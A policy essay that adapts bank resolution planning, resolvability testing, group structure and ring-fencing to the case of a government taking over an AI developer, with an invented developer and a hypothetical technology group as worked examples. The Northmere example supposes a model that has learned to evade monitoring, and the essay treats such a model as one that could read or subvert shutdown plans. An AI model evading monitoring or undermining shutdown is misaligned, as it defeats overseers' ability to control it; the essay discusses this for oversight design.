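Several developers already publish safety frameworks, which look a little like living wills. They list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches them. Part of a resolution plan could come from these frameworks, especially its account of the dangers. But they are generally written for a company still run by its present managers, and do not explain how anyone else could run it.

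| | Title I plan | Euro-area resolution plan | Developer's safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The bank | The resolution authority | The developer |
| Situation it covers | Bankruptcy of the group | Takeover by the authority | A model reaching a dangerous capability |
| Who judges it | Federal Reserve and FDIC | The authority | Mainly the developer |
| Sanction | Tighter limits, eventually forced sales | Orders to remove obstacles | Depends on where the developer operates |
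| Who can weaken the requirements | Congress, or regulators within the statute | EU legislators, or the authority within the law | Largely the developer |

Some of these frameworks now have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But developers choose most of their own commitments and can change them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw a model from the market.

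Anthropic's framework shows why it matters who can rewrite the plan. In 2023 the company promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, and in February 2026 it dropped that promise without needing a regulator's permission. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may achieve little while its rivals continue. But an authority has nothing to enforce in a crisis if the company can withdraw its promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. Wells Fargo, by contrast, could not escape its 2016 restrictions by rewriting the standard its plan had failed, because regulators had set that standard.

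Governments can weaken requirements too, as the 2026 reforms show. The FDIC had waived parts of its planning rule through informal guidance before it proposed to change the text. It then had to publish the proposal, explain it and invite objections, which is more demanding than a company revising its own policy.

### A contents page for an AI developer's plan

The developer could write the parts of the plan that outsiders can check, while the authority makes the decisions about the takeover itself. The authority would keep its strategy from the developer's managers, who might otherwise prepare to obstruct it, but a court and a small legislative committee could inspect the whole plan. No law requires such a plan, and nobody appears to have proposed it in this form.

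| Part of the plan | What it would contain | Who should write it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public summary | The company's main services, and the aims and limits of a takeover | Authority | Everyone |
| 2. Ownership and control | Companies in the group, major investors, voting rights, and who can give binding orders | Developer | Mostly public; private contracts confidential |
| 3. Models and computing | Where the weights and backups are, and which data centres run them | Developer; authority checks by inspection | A few named officials and staff |
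| 4. People and access | Staff needed in the first week, and how to replace passwords and approvals | Developer; authority tests it | A few named officials and staff |
| 5. Essential users | Hospitals, public agencies and others that need continued service, with possible substitutes | Developer, after consulting users | Authority; each user sees its own entry |
| 6. Known dangers | Capability tests, serious incidents and unresolved disagreements about them | Developer and independent testers, separately | Public summary; dangerous details secret |
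| 7. Isolation and shutdown | Step-by-step instructions for each model, including what would stop working | Developer; authority's engineers rehearse it | Named people only, and no system a model can read |
| 8. Expected obstacles | Contracts, technical dependencies or foreign laws that could delay a takeover | Developer first, then authority | Authority and developer |
| 9. Takeover strategy | Which companies to seize, in what order, and who would replace the managers | Authority | Authority, court and legislative committee |
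| 10. Money and valuation | Running costs for six months, sources of cash, and a method for valuing the owners' claims | Developer supplies accounts; independent valuer writes the method | Method public; figures confidential |
| 11. Ending state control | Conditions for returning, selling or closing the company, and for deleting a model | Authority | Public, except for technical details |
| 12. Readiness report | What the latest tests found, and deadlines for repairs | Authority, with a reply from the developer | Public summary; weaknesses secret until repaired |

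## Preparing an AI developer so that it can be taken over

A plan might tell an official to cut off a dangerous model on Friday night and keep a hospital service running over the weekend. The plan will fail if nobody at the company knows where all the copies of the model are, or if the hospital service needs the same computers as the model. British and euro-area authorities make banks fix similar problems long before a crisis and then rehearse.

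### What a bank must have ready

A bank starts preparing by identifying its critical functions, the activities whose interruption would hurt the wider economy, such as taking deposits and making payments. It then identifies everything those functions depend on. Under the Single Resolution Board's *Operational guidance on operational continuity in resolution* (2025), a service is critical if losing it would stop or seriously hamper a critical function and the bank could not replace it in time with something comparable. The replacement only has to be good enough for a crisis. Payment software that takes a year to replace would be critical, but printing that several local firms could take over would not.

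For each critical service, the bank records which company in the group provides it, who runs it, which contracts govern it and what buildings, software and licences it needs, including where these are and whether the bank owns or rents them. The bank also has to consider staff formally employed by a part of the group that the authority might sell or close. The Financial Stability Board counts it as an obstacle to resolution if a bank cannot quickly say who owns the assets behind its shared services or where the key staff work.

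Speed matters because the authority may have only a weekend to act. Under its Resolvability Assessment Framework, the Bank of England expects the largest British banks to have enough money for a resolution, to keep doing business throughout it, and to coordinate and communicate well. Smith (2026), in *Preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment*, gave the banks' finance chiefs a timetable for testing whether they could keep doing business. A bank has 48 hours to produce details of its financial contracts, and 48 hours to list the debts that a bail-in might cover. It has two weeks to rank every credible way of restructuring itself. The Bank of England then picks one or more of the difficult options, and the bank has four weeks to explain in detail how it would carry them out. It also has a week to draft a transitional service agreement, under which one part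 of a divided group keeps supplying services to another.

These tests all use the same imagined crisis. Banks must assume that their reputation has already suffered, and should allow for staff shortages and computer failures.

Authorities also want banks to be easy to sell, whole or in parts. The FDIC found in 2023 that running a failed bank through a bridge bank was difficult and costly, and its chairman, Travis Hill, generally prefers a sale over the weekend, according to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill highlights lessons from large bank failures and resolution planning reforms* (2025). The FDIC's proposed premium discount could also reward banks for giving it access to their outside suppliers before a failure, according to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026). In the euro area, banks write reports on which parts they could split off and playbooks for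 transferring them. They have until 2027 to show that they could carry out these plans.

### What the latest assessments found

The Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024) covered eight banks and found nothing likely to prevent a resolution. It found one "shortcoming", a problem that might complicate a resolution, at Standard Chartered. The bank had identified ways to restructure itself but could not adequately plan how to carry them out. Barclays had still not shown that it could value its business quickly enough, a problem left over from the 2022 assessment. The quality of the data and documents that managers would rely on in a crisis varied widely across the eight banks. The next findings are due in June 2027.

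The Single Resolution Board's *Resolvability of Banking Union banks* (2026) reports progress in every area it assesses, with the main gaps in valuation, separating and transferring businesses, and communication. The Board's teams judge how much each capability matters to the resolution strategy and how fully the bank has built it. They combine these judgments into a rating that ranges from "no material issues" to "impediment", meaning the authority could not carry out part of its strategy. A bank with an impediment or a severe shortcoming may face a formal order to fix it.

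The Board learned from past crises that banks under stress could not reliably collect valuation data on demand, so it now wants each bank to keep a permanent, regularly updated store of this data. Banks have until 2030 to meet all its expectations on valuation. Testing is also replacing paperwork as the main evidence of readiness. In 2025 banks had to report their cash position daily for five working days in a row, and for 2026 the Board planned more than 200 tests, mostly simulations, across 78 banks.

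The Single Resolution Board and the Bank of England both have reasons to distrust a firm's self-assessment. When the Board and a bank disagreed about a long-established requirement, it was usually because the bank considered itself compliant and the Board's team considered it only largely compliant. At some British banks, internal auditors found minor problems while the Bank of England found more serious ones. Banks did better if they ran drills in real time, with directors responding to information as it came in. Some asked an outsider to play the independent valuer whom the Bank of England would appoint, and found weaknesses they could then fix. None of this measures whether the authorities themselves are ready, which the British assessment does not cover.

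### An asset map for an AI developer

Like a bank, an AI developer could begin by identifying its critical functions. An advertising agency can switch to another company's model in an afternoon, but a hospital may need weeks to check that a replacement is safe for patients. The developer's list also needs to include some functions that no customer pays for, such as guarding its model weights and monitoring its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). If the company stops doing either, people outside it may suffer, just as they would if a bank stopped making payments.

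No regulator appears to require this kind of inventory. The map below illustrates what an official would need, and so what the developer would have to prepare.

| Asset | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Location of every running copy of the dangerous model, and a tested way to cut it off | All stored copies, including backups, compressed versions and copies held by partners | Evidence from storage and network records that the list is complete |
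| Encryption keys and administrator credentials | Control of the master accounts without the old managers' help | Everyone who can copy weights or create accounts | New keys and passwords throughout |
| Training code and data | A freeze on changes and deletions | An untouched copy for investigators | A record of how the company trained the dangerous model, and on whose data |
| Unreleased models and running agents | What is running, what it can reach and how to stop it | Test results, and tasks that the agents left unfinished | A search for hidden accounts, scheduled jobs and copied files |
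| Computing clusters | A person at each data centre who can act at once | Who owns, rents and operates each cluster, and which services share it | Bills falling due, and spare capacity for essential services |
| Safety and security teams | Who is on duty, with private phone numbers | Recent incidents and unresolved warnings | A trained deputy for each role |
| Key researchers | The few people who best understand the dangerous model | Their advice on what could go wrong | Work that only one person can do, and what would persuade that person to stay |
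| Government and hospital customers | Which services would stop along with the dangerous model | Whom to call, and how long each customer can cope | A tested substitute for each essential service |

Weights are hard to list because engineers copy them constantly. A popular model runs on many machines at once, and staff may also keep earlier versions, compressed versions and versions adapted for particular customers. A list compiled by asking staff would soon be out of date. The developer would do better to follow the euro-area approach and maintain the list continuously from its storage records. If the dangerous model might be able to alter those records, someone should also check them against the cloud providers' logs.

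If the company stores its weights in encrypted form, the official can make every stored copy useless at once by destroying the key. This does not stop copies that are already running, since those machines have decrypted the weights to use them. Destroying the key could also permanently destroy an asset worth billions of dollars, so the law should say who may order it.

The authority could test the map with a timed exercise, as the Bank of England does. It would choose which model to use, then give the developer an hour to isolate a harmless stand-in for that model and a day to list all the copies. It would then spend a week looking for copies the developer had missed. Senior managers would have to stay out of the exercise, and the company's messaging system should be off, because an official might have neither during a real takeover.

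### Working through an invented developer

Northmere is an invented company with 800 employees. Forty hospitals use its older model to summarize patient records. Its newest model, still unreleased, does much of the company's programming. Northmere owns one computing cluster and rents two others. Testers find that the new model has learned to evade monitoring, and an official arrives with orders to cut off that model and keep the hospital service running.

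Northmere's list shows six copies of the new model's weights, but storage records show nine. An engineer made two backups before a risky software update and forgot them, and another team put a compressed version on a rented cluster to test its speed.

Any two of the chief executive, the chief technology officer and the head of security can together unlock Northmere's master encryption key. Requiring two people is a sensible precaution against a rogue employee, but the official has just dismissed the chief executive and the chief technology officer, and the head of security cannot unlock the key alone. Northmere should have had at least five keyholders, with three or more in jobs that would survive a takeover.

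About 400 copies of the new model are working as agents, all through one shared account. Blocking that account would stop them all within seconds, but it would also stop the program that watches for intruders, which uses the same account. The security team then couldn't monitor the network just when a thief might try to exploit the confusion.

The hospital service passes the test for a critical function, because doctors rely on the summaries and each hospital would need about six weeks to check a substitute. The older model runs safely on a rented cluster, but the filter that removes dangerous medical advice from its answers runs on Northmere's own cluster, next to the new model. If the official disconnects that cluster, the hospitals will lose the service or receive unfiltered answers.

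When the filter breaks, Northmere's engineers normally ask the new model to repair it. Only one of them has repaired it by hand in the past year, and she is on holiday. Real developers can also come to depend on a model in this way. According to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog essay by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, staff at Elon Musk's xAI reportedly used Anthropic's Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off.

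Northmere therefore has four single points of failure: the keyholders, the shared account, the filter's location and one engineer. None would stand out on a simple list of assets. The company could have found them by crossing out one person, account or cluster at a time and asking whether an official could still isolate the new model and serve the hospitals. Most of the repairs are cheap. Within a few weeks, Northmere could appoint more keyholders, give the security program its own account, move the filter and train a second engineer. Splitting the hospital business into a separate company would be a much larger job.

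### What nobody can write down

In jhallard's view, a government could seize a frontier developer's computers and files without gaining its ability to build leading models. No developer has a reliable method for making a better model. Researchers choose some settings by guesswork, and experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody can explain. The knowledge of a few people can decide whether a company leads the field. Many of them are already rich, and non-compete agreements do not bind them in California. In a scenario jhallard imagines, three or four important people leave within a month of the government forcing changes to a model. Their colleagues inherit fragile systems they do not fully understand, and reorganizing the teams slows down everyone else.

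The essay also cites Meta, which hired researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and by early 2026 had still not rejoined the leading American developers. This is suggestive, but Meta may have lagged for other reasons, such as poor management. The rest of the essay's evidence is one insider's impression and an openly invented scenario. Still, it is hard to dispute that researchers cannot explain in a manual why an experiment worked if they do not know themselves.

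How much the official needs the staff's unwritten knowledge depends on what the official wants to do. Finding copies of a model, changing keys and cutting the model off are procedures that a competent stranger can follow if someone has tested the instructions. Running an older model for hospitals is routine on most days, though an unusual fault may need the engineer who built the system. Judging whether a dangerous model is safe to switch on again takes more experience, because written test results may omit what the people who worked with it noticed. Training a more capable successor probably depends most on unwritten knowledge, but an authority that intervened for safety doesn't need to do that.

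Northmere should therefore concentrate on documenting its hospital service and what its staff know about the new model's behaviour. It could give the manual to an engineer from another team, simulate a fault and record every question the engineer has to ask, since each would reveal something missing from the manual. Moving staff between teams would also help, because people often learn a system by repairing it alongside someone who knows it.

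Some knowledge will remain with particular people, so the company also needs a way to keep them. The Bank of England expects banks to give people in key roles good reason to stay during a resolution. A developer could agree on retention payments in advance, but a bonus may mean little to a researcher who is already a multimillionaire. Such people might care more about whether the takeover is justified, which is a practical reason to show them the evidence on the first day.

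Automation may gradually reduce the problem. Developers want to automate as much of their research as possible, and jhallard expects a company run by 15 executives with mostly automated research to be far easier for a government to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. Nobody knows how quickly research will be automated or how far automation will go. With enough automation, an official might learn how a system works by asking a model that has read all the company's code. That would be unwise if the model is the reason for the takeover, so the developer should keep an older, well-understood model that can answer the same questions.

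### A guide for thieves and spies

A complete map, like the confidential parts of a resolution plan, would help a thief, and it would also show a foreign intelligence service which researchers to recruit. But the developer needs most of this information for its own security. Northmere could not protect three copies of its model because it did not know it had them. The extra danger comes from gathering everything in one document and sharing it with outsiders.

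The developer could reduce that danger by keeping the full map itself and giving the authority only an outline, with the number of copies and a contact at each site. A court could hold a sealed version with exact locations, in case the managers refused to hand over theirs.

Emergency credentials are more dangerous than the map, because a thief could use them to get in. The authority needs some way past uncooperative managers, but a password in a government safe is the kind of back door that Mehta fears. One compromise is to divide the credential between the authority, a court and an independent custodian. Any two could use it together, and using it would set off an alarm at the company. The credential should also allow them to stop a model but not to copy it. A spy who stole it could then cause an outage, which is harmful but reversible, but could not take the weights, a theft that could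 never be reversed. An official who later needed a copy as evidence would have to get it from the company's security staff under a court order.

Even with these precautions, the arrangement adds a possible way into the company's systems. It is worth having only if the authority can protect its share of the credential at least as well as the developer protects its weights.

### Whether readiness invites seizure

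Preparation removes some of the practical obstacles that now discourage governments from seizing AI developers. If jhallard is right, a government that takes over an unwilling company today may lose the company's best people, and the model it wanted may lose its lead within about three months. Good manuals and trained deputies would make a takeover more likely to succeed, including one by a government that wants the technology for surveillance or wants to punish a political opponent.

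But governments already intervene in unprepared companies, and the lack of preparation makes their interventions cruder. Anthropic, for instance, could have kept serving Americans after the export-control directive on Fable 5 if it had had a working nationality check. Officials might also have issued such an order more readily if they had expected it to do less damage, so this example only partly answers the objection.

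A better answer is to limit what the company prepares. Northmere can make it easy for an official to stop a model, guard the weights and keep service running for hospitals, but not write a handbook for training the next model. An authority concerned with safety would have what it needs, while a government that wanted to keep developing frontier models would still depend on researchers who can refuse to work for it.

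This protection is incomplete, since the existing weights would be valuable for at least a few months. It will also weaken if AI does more of the research, whether or not anyone has drawn up a map. The law would then have to do more to restrain the government, through narrow triggers for a takeover and a court that can refuse one.

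## Which company in the group to take over, and what to separate beforehand

Northmere was a single invented company, so the official knew which company to take over, but real developers often belong to groups. The FDIC's *Resolution of Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013) describes the largest American banks as hundreds or even thousands of connected companies that share money and services, with lines of business that often span several of them. If an authority takes over the wrong company, another company in the group may own the servers or employ the engineers it needs. Banking authorities therefore decide in advance which company to take over, and Britain also makes its largest banks separate some activities long before a crisis.

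### Single point of entry

The parent of a big American bank does little banking itself. It sells shares and bonds to investors and passes much of the money to its subsidiaries, which take deposits, trade securities and deal with customers. The FDIC can therefore put the parent into resolution while the subsidiaries stay open.

1. As receiver of the parent, the FDIC moves its assets into a bridge company without needing any creditor's consent. These are mainly the parent's shares in its subsidiaries and the loans it has made to them.
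2. The shareholders and most of the parent's unsecured creditors stay behind. Essential suppliers are an exception, because the bridge company needs them and takes over their bills.
3. The bridge company uses the parent's resources to repair the subsidiary that made the losses, for example by cancelling a loan to it.
4. Independent experts value the bridge company. The creditors left behind then exchange their claims for shares and bonds in a new company that succeeds it.

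Suppose a banking group has assets of 1,000. Its subsidiaries owe 820 to depositors and other creditors, the parent owes 100 to its bondholders, and the remaining 80 belongs to the shareholders. The group then loses 100.

| | Before the loss | After the loss | In the bridge company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Operating liabilities | 820 | 820 | 820 |
| Parent's bonds | 100 | 100 | Left in the receivership |
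| Equity | 80 | −20 | 80 |

The loss wipes out the shareholders and leaves the group owing 920 against assets of 900. Because the bonds stay behind, the bridge company owes only 820 and is worth 80. The bondholders had claims of 100 and receive a company worth 80, so they lose 20. Depositors and the subsidiaries' other creditors lose nothing. The bridge company also has slightly more equity relative to its assets than the old group had before the loss, with 80 on assets of 900 instead of 1,000.

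The FDIC's example works the same way on a larger scale. An imaginary ABC Universal Holdings loses up to $155 billion. Shareholders lose $128 billion, holders of junior bonds lose $15 billion, and the other bondholders lose $12 billion of the $120 billion they are owed. In place of the remaining $108 billion, these other bondholders receive $100 billion of shares in the new company and $8 billion of its debt. Because the experts may have valued the company too low, everyone who lost money also gets options or similar rights, which pay out only if it is worth more.

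This works only if the parent has enough equity and debt to absorb the loss. If the group in the table had lost 200, its remaining assets of 800 would not have covered its operating liabilities of 820, even if the bondholders had lost everything. The FDIC warned in 2013 that the worst-hit subsidiaries would then need their own receiverships, in which uninsured depositors could lose money. American rules now require the parents of the biggest banks to hold a minimum amount of long-term debt and to keep their other obligations simple, an arrangement known as a "clean holding company".

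According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the FDIC's chairman has questioned whether a group that plans for single point of entry should also have to file a plan for its insured bank, since the bank would not go into receivership. The loss of 200 is a reason to keep some plan for the bank anyway.

All eight globally systemic American banks had chosen this strategy for their bankruptcy plans by 2019. The FDIC thinks the strategy suits them because their companies depend on one another so heavily that closing one would disrupt the rest. The FDIC considers it less suitable for large regional banks, where almost all the business is in the insured bank.

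### Multiple point of entry

In the euro area, the Single Resolution Board planned in 2025 to resolve 92 of its 115 banks if they failed, and to liquidate the other 23. Of the resolution plans, 89% use a single point of entry, and the rest, including those for the Spanish banks Santander and BBVA, use several. HSBC's *Resolvability Assessment Framework* (2022) also divides that bank into several resolution groups.

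Santander operates in Europe and the Americas. According to its *Resolution Plan for U.S. Operations* (2025), each local business manages its own capital and cash and does not regularly rely on the parent for either. National authorities could therefore resolve or sell one of them without causing the others to fail. BBVA's subsidiaries likewise raise money locally, mostly from depositors, and can borrow from the group only at market prices. BBVA Research's *Resolution Strategy* (2015) argues that a global bank's resolution plan should match how the bank operated before it failed.

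The choice matters most when one part of a group suffers nearly all the losses. Suppose the bank in the table consisted of two independent halves, East and West, each with assets of 500, operating liabilities of 410, bonds of 50 and equity of 40. If East loses 100, it has 400 left, so its shareholders and bondholders lose everything and its other creditors are still short by 10. West's creditors lose nothing. With a single point of entry, the parent's whole cushion of 180 would be available to cover East's losses, and East's depositors would be safe.

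Central control lets a group use all its resources in whichever part is in trouble, but it requires every local regulator to trust that the parent will send help when needed. A regulator that doubts this may hold on to local assets in a crisis, which could make the plan fail. Independent subsidiaries require less trust, but each must keep its own reserves, and money that would save one may go unused in another.

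Multiple entry can also be complicated. If Santander failed together with its American business, the Bankruptcy Code would cover the American holding company and its car-loan business, and the FDIC would take over the insured bank. Two other bodies would deal with the New York branch and the securities firm.

Santander's businesses are not fully independent either. They share software and data centres run by separate companies within the group, which Santander calls "Factories". The Factories have their own capital, earn their income by charging the group's banks, and provide each service under a detailed contract on the terms unrelated companies would agree. If a bank leaves the group, the Factories should be able to keep serving it as a paying customer. In 2013 the FDIC doubted that independent subsidiaries would solve every such problem, because a resolution might still need foreign authorities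 to keep some services running.

### Ring-fencing in Britain

Britain requires its largest retail banking groups to keep deposits from households and small businesses, along with the related payments and overdrafts, in a bank that is permanently ring-fenced from the rest of the group. A commission chaired by the economist John Vickers recommended this in 2011, and the rules took effect in 2019. The ring-fenced bank can make ordinary loans, but it cannot trade for its own profit, can sell only simple derivatives and can lend to few kinds of financial institution.

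The ring-fenced bank must treat the rest of its group much as it would an outsider. It deals with the investment bank on ordinary commercial terms, can lend it only a limited amount, and has independent directors on its own board. If the investment bank fails, the authority should be able to separate the two without closing anyone's current account.

The ring-fencing rules apply to groups with at least £35 billion of retail deposits. Linklaters' *HM Treasury set out plans to ease ring fencing rules for banks* lists Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK among them. The government raised the threshold from £25 billion in February 2025 and also let ring-fenced banks buy small stakes in smaller British businesses, though the banks have made little use of this.

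A larger reform is under way. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) concluded in May that ring-fencing still supports financial stability but should be more flexible. In July, HM Treasury consulted on a "New Growth Allowance", which would let a ring-fenced bank do some otherwise forbidden business, up to 10% of its credit-risk-weighted assets, averaged over three years. Ring-fenced banks could also sell more kinds of derivative and lend to more kinds of fund. The final rules should follow in 2027.

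The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, wants to make it easier for ring-fenced banks to share services with the rest of their group. At present a ring-fenced bank cannot rely on the group's investment bank for its computer systems or back-office work. According to Retail Banker International, the regulator thinks it can relax this rule safely, partly because resolution planning has improved since it wrote the rule. Some in the industry had wanted the government to abolish ring-fencing, according to MPA's *UK banks gain more lending flexibility under revised ring-fencing regime*.

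The drawbacks of ring-fencing are easier to observe than the benefits. Between 2010 and 2019, ring-fenced banks paid about 0.7 percentage points less for retail deposits than for funding from financial markets. A group that can no longer use those deposits outside the ring fence pays about £700,000 more a year for every £100 million it has to replace. Growing businesses also have to change banks, or move to another part of the same group, once they need products that a ring-fenced bank cannot sell.

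Households gained some of what investment banks lost. In *Separating Retail and Investment Banking* (2020), Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott found that the affected groups shifted away from capital markets and towards mortgages, which became cheaper. Smaller mortgage lenders came under pressure and took more risk. The main benefit is untested, because none of the ring-fenced groups has failed since 2019. The Treasury's favourable verdict therefore relies on a prediction that the fence would hold in a crisis.

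### What comes with each AI company

An authority taking over an AI developer needs the weights, the staff who run them, the computing power and the customer contracts. Developers rarely disclose which legal entity owns their weights, so the entries for weights below are inferences from how each group is organized and who signs its contracts.

| Developer | Weights | Staff and customer contracts | Computing power | What else the top company brings |
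|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably OpenAI Group or a company it owns | Operating companies below OpenAI Group | Mostly rented, some through joint ventures | The OpenAI Foundation's charitable work |
| Anthropic | Probably Anthropic PBC | Mainly Anthropic PBC | Mostly rented | Very little |
| Google DeepMind | Probably Google LLC | Google companies, and a research company in London | Mostly Google's own data centres and chips | Search, YouTube, Android and Google Cloud |
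| xAI | Probably an xAI company inside SpaceX | xAI companies | Largely the group's own clusters | Rockets, Starlink satellites and the social network X |
| Meta | Probably Meta Platforms | Meta Platforms and its subsidiaries | Its own data centres, and some leased ones | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation sits at the top of OpenAI and controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning that its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The Foundation held only about a quarter of the shares when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, but it appoints the directors. An authority should probably take over OpenAI Group, which controls the operating companies, and suspend the Foundation's power over the board. It would not need to take over the Foundation, a charity, as well.

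Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and almost everything it does concerns AI, so it looks like the easiest group to take over. But many of its customers have contracts with the top company itself, and putting that company into receivership might give them, and the cloud providers, a right to cancel. A bank avoids this problem because its customers have contracts with subsidiaries that never enter resolution. Anthropic could reduce the problem by placing a clean holding company above the present one.

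The other developers belong to much larger businesses. An authority that took over Alphabet to control one Gemini model would also be responsible for the world's most popular search engine. If it took over SpaceX, it would control the company that launches American astronauts and military satellites. If it took over Meta, it would run a messaging service used by more than two billion people. No government should want to run a social network because of a dangerous model, and many citizens would suspect that the model was only a pretext. These companies are also worth so much that even brief control could lead to enormous claims for compensation.

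Taking over a subsidiary instead of the parent would avoid this if the right one existed. Google DeepMind's London company employs many important researchers, but it does research for the rest of the group and probably doesn't control the data centres or the customer contracts. Meta's AI laboratory is a division of Meta, so there is no separate company to take over.

Single point of entry was designed both to assign losses and to transfer control. A solvent developer has no losses to assign, but the transfer of control would still be useful. Whoever votes the parent's shares in its subsidiaries can replace their directors and give orders throughout the group. At OpenAI or Anthropic, this is a reason to take over a company near the top of the group. At Alphabet, SpaceX or Meta, the authority would do better to control a single subsidiary, provided the group has already moved what the authority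 needs into it.

### A separate company for frontier models

No country requires a technology group to ring-fence its frontier AI work. This section uses a hypothetical group, Calder, to illustrate what ring-fencing would involve. Calder sells advertising, runs a popular search service and trains frontier models on its own chips.

Calder's frontier company would own the weights of every model above a set level of capability, along with the encryption keys and the software for training and testing. It would employ the researchers and security staff, and sign the contracts with outside customers. Advertising, search and the less capable models would stay outside the frontier company. Calder's search service could query a frontier model as any other customer would, but it could not keep a copy of the weights.

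Calder's fence would need different rules from the British one, because it would surround the dangerous business and keep the weights in, whereas the British fence surrounds the safe business and keeps losses out. A bank can tolerate small exceptions because 10% of its assets can cause only limited losses. But 10% of Calder's computing power might be enough to train a dangerous model, and a three-month training run would barely change a three-year average. Calder's fence could therefore exempt harmless work, but not everything below a certain size.

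The models that belong inside the boundary would also change over time. An advertising team outside it might adapt a modest model until it could break into computer systems, and the model would then belong inside. British banks have a similar difficulty with businesses that outgrow the ring-fenced bank, but a growing business does not usually become dangerous overnight, as a model might. Calder would therefore have to test models on both sides of the boundary.

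Moving all the chips into the frontier company would leave the search service without any. Dividing them permanently would waste capacity, since the two are busy at different times. A better arrangement, based on Santander's Factories, would be for a third company to own the data centres and rent computing power to both under written contracts. The contract with the frontier company would continue during a takeover, and the authority could order the computing company to cut off a particular model.

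A low price for chips hides how much the frontier company depends on its parent. Suppose it rents 60,000 chips from Calder all year, and outsiders would pay $2 an hour for each. The bill should be about $1.05 billion. If Calder charges only its own cost of $1.20 an hour, the bill falls to $0.63 billion and the frontier company's finances look $420 million a year better than they are. An official would discover the true cost only when Calder ended the discount. Where outsiders rent similar chips, the price they pay is a good guide. A chip that Calder designs and never sells has no market price, so an auditor would have to estimate one from its cost and performance.

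**Data** is harder to price, because Calder still has its search records after sharing them. A fixed yearly fee would be simpler than a price per record. For a takeover, the terms matter more than the fee. The frontier company needs a lasting right to keep the data it has already used, so that investigators can work out how a model learned to do something dangerous. It does not need to keep receiving people's searches, and there are good privacy reasons to end that supply once the government is in charge.

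**Cash.** The frontier company would probably lose money. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites forecasts from early 2026 that OpenAI would spend more cash than it took in until 2030. Independent developers cover such shortfalls by raising money from investors, who are unlikely to fund a company the state has just seized. The invented figures below, in billions of dollars a year, show how the shortfall at Calder's frontier company might change.

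| | Normal year | Calder stops buying | Calder stops buying and the authority stops training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from outside customers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income from Calder | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Staff, security and other costs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shortfall | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.80 |

Without its parent, the company would need $750 million to survive for six months. If the authority stopped training new models, which is the company's most expensive activity, and returned two thirds of the rented chips, the company would need about $400 million. A takeover for safety would therefore be cheaper than carrying on as a leading developer, but only if the rental contract allows the company to return chips early. Income from outside customers would fall if they were paying for the dangerous model.

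The frontier company could not operate for long without its parent's cash. The law could therefore require Calder to set aside a reserve it cannot withdraw, large enough to keep the frontier company operating for six months without its support, and to promise to keep buying the safe models during a takeover. This should be easier than in banking, where the parent is often in trouble too. Calder would still have a profitable advertising business and should be able to afford the $750 million reserve.

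Staff would be harder to keep. Calder could offer the frontier company's researchers jobs in its advertising division the day after a takeover, and their shares in Calder would give them a reason to accept. The law could forbid Calder to recruit them for a few months, but it could not make them stay.

### What Calder would lose

The fence between its companies would slow Calder down. Its researchers now see at once how people use a new model, and they can ask the chip designers to change the next chip to suit it. Much of this would require contracts and approvals. To use search's spare chips for training overnight, one company would have to rent them from the other. Some cooperation could continue under standing agreements, but managers would have less reason to share an idea if the profits might go to the other company.

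Separation might make some models less safe. If the people who know how a model misbehaves in the search service work for another company, they may be slower to warn the people who trained it. Calder would therefore have to exempt safety reports from the limits on sharing information.

A smaller fence would bring some of the benefit at much lower cost. Calder could put its service for hospitals into a separate company, with its own copy of a well-understood older model, its own filter and enough rented computing power to run both. This is closer to the British idea of protecting what the public depends on. It would also suit OpenAI and Anthropic, where a fence around frontier work would enclose nearly the whole business. The hospital company would not need to do frontier research and might cover its own costs. Separating it would let an official act against the dangerous model without interrupting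 the hospitals' service, though it would not help the official find that model.

For a group like Calder, the larger fence seems justified if the developer is at or near the frontier. Without it, the state would have to choose in a crisis between taking over the search engine too and leaving the dangerous model with managers who have refused to contain it. A group whose models are well behind the leaders could wait. A size threshold, like the British one for deposits, is a reasonable way to choose which groups need the fence. Research spending would be a better measure of size than total revenue, since a large retailer may do no frontier work.

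### A "Glass-Steagall for AI"

Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes a much stricter separation, modelled on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933. That act separated ordinary banks from investment banks and forced J. P. Morgan & Co. to split in two. Congress repealed much of it in 1999. Ramzanali's proposal would forbid companies that develop AI models, or software that uses AI, from owning data centres, chip factories, power plants or cloud businesses. They could still rent computing power from other companies.

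Separating AI developers from cloud and chip companies is meant to prevent a financial crash, or at least a second one, since Ramzanali expects Congress to act only after the first. Cloud and chip companies now invest in AI developers, which spend much of the money on cloud services and chips. Enthusiasm for models therefore creates demand for data centres, and trouble at one company can spread quickly to the others. Under separate ownership, a cloud company would have less reason to subsidize a developer, and the developer would have to raise money from investors who were not also its suppliers.

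Today's companies would have to change drastically. Alphabet would sell Google Cloud and its chip business, and Microsoft would give up its cloud business, Azure. Amazon's cloud company would separate from the retail business and give up its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia would sell its investments in dozens of AI companies, and OpenAI would leave its data-centre joint ventures. SpaceX would have to give up either xAI or its plan for data centres in space.

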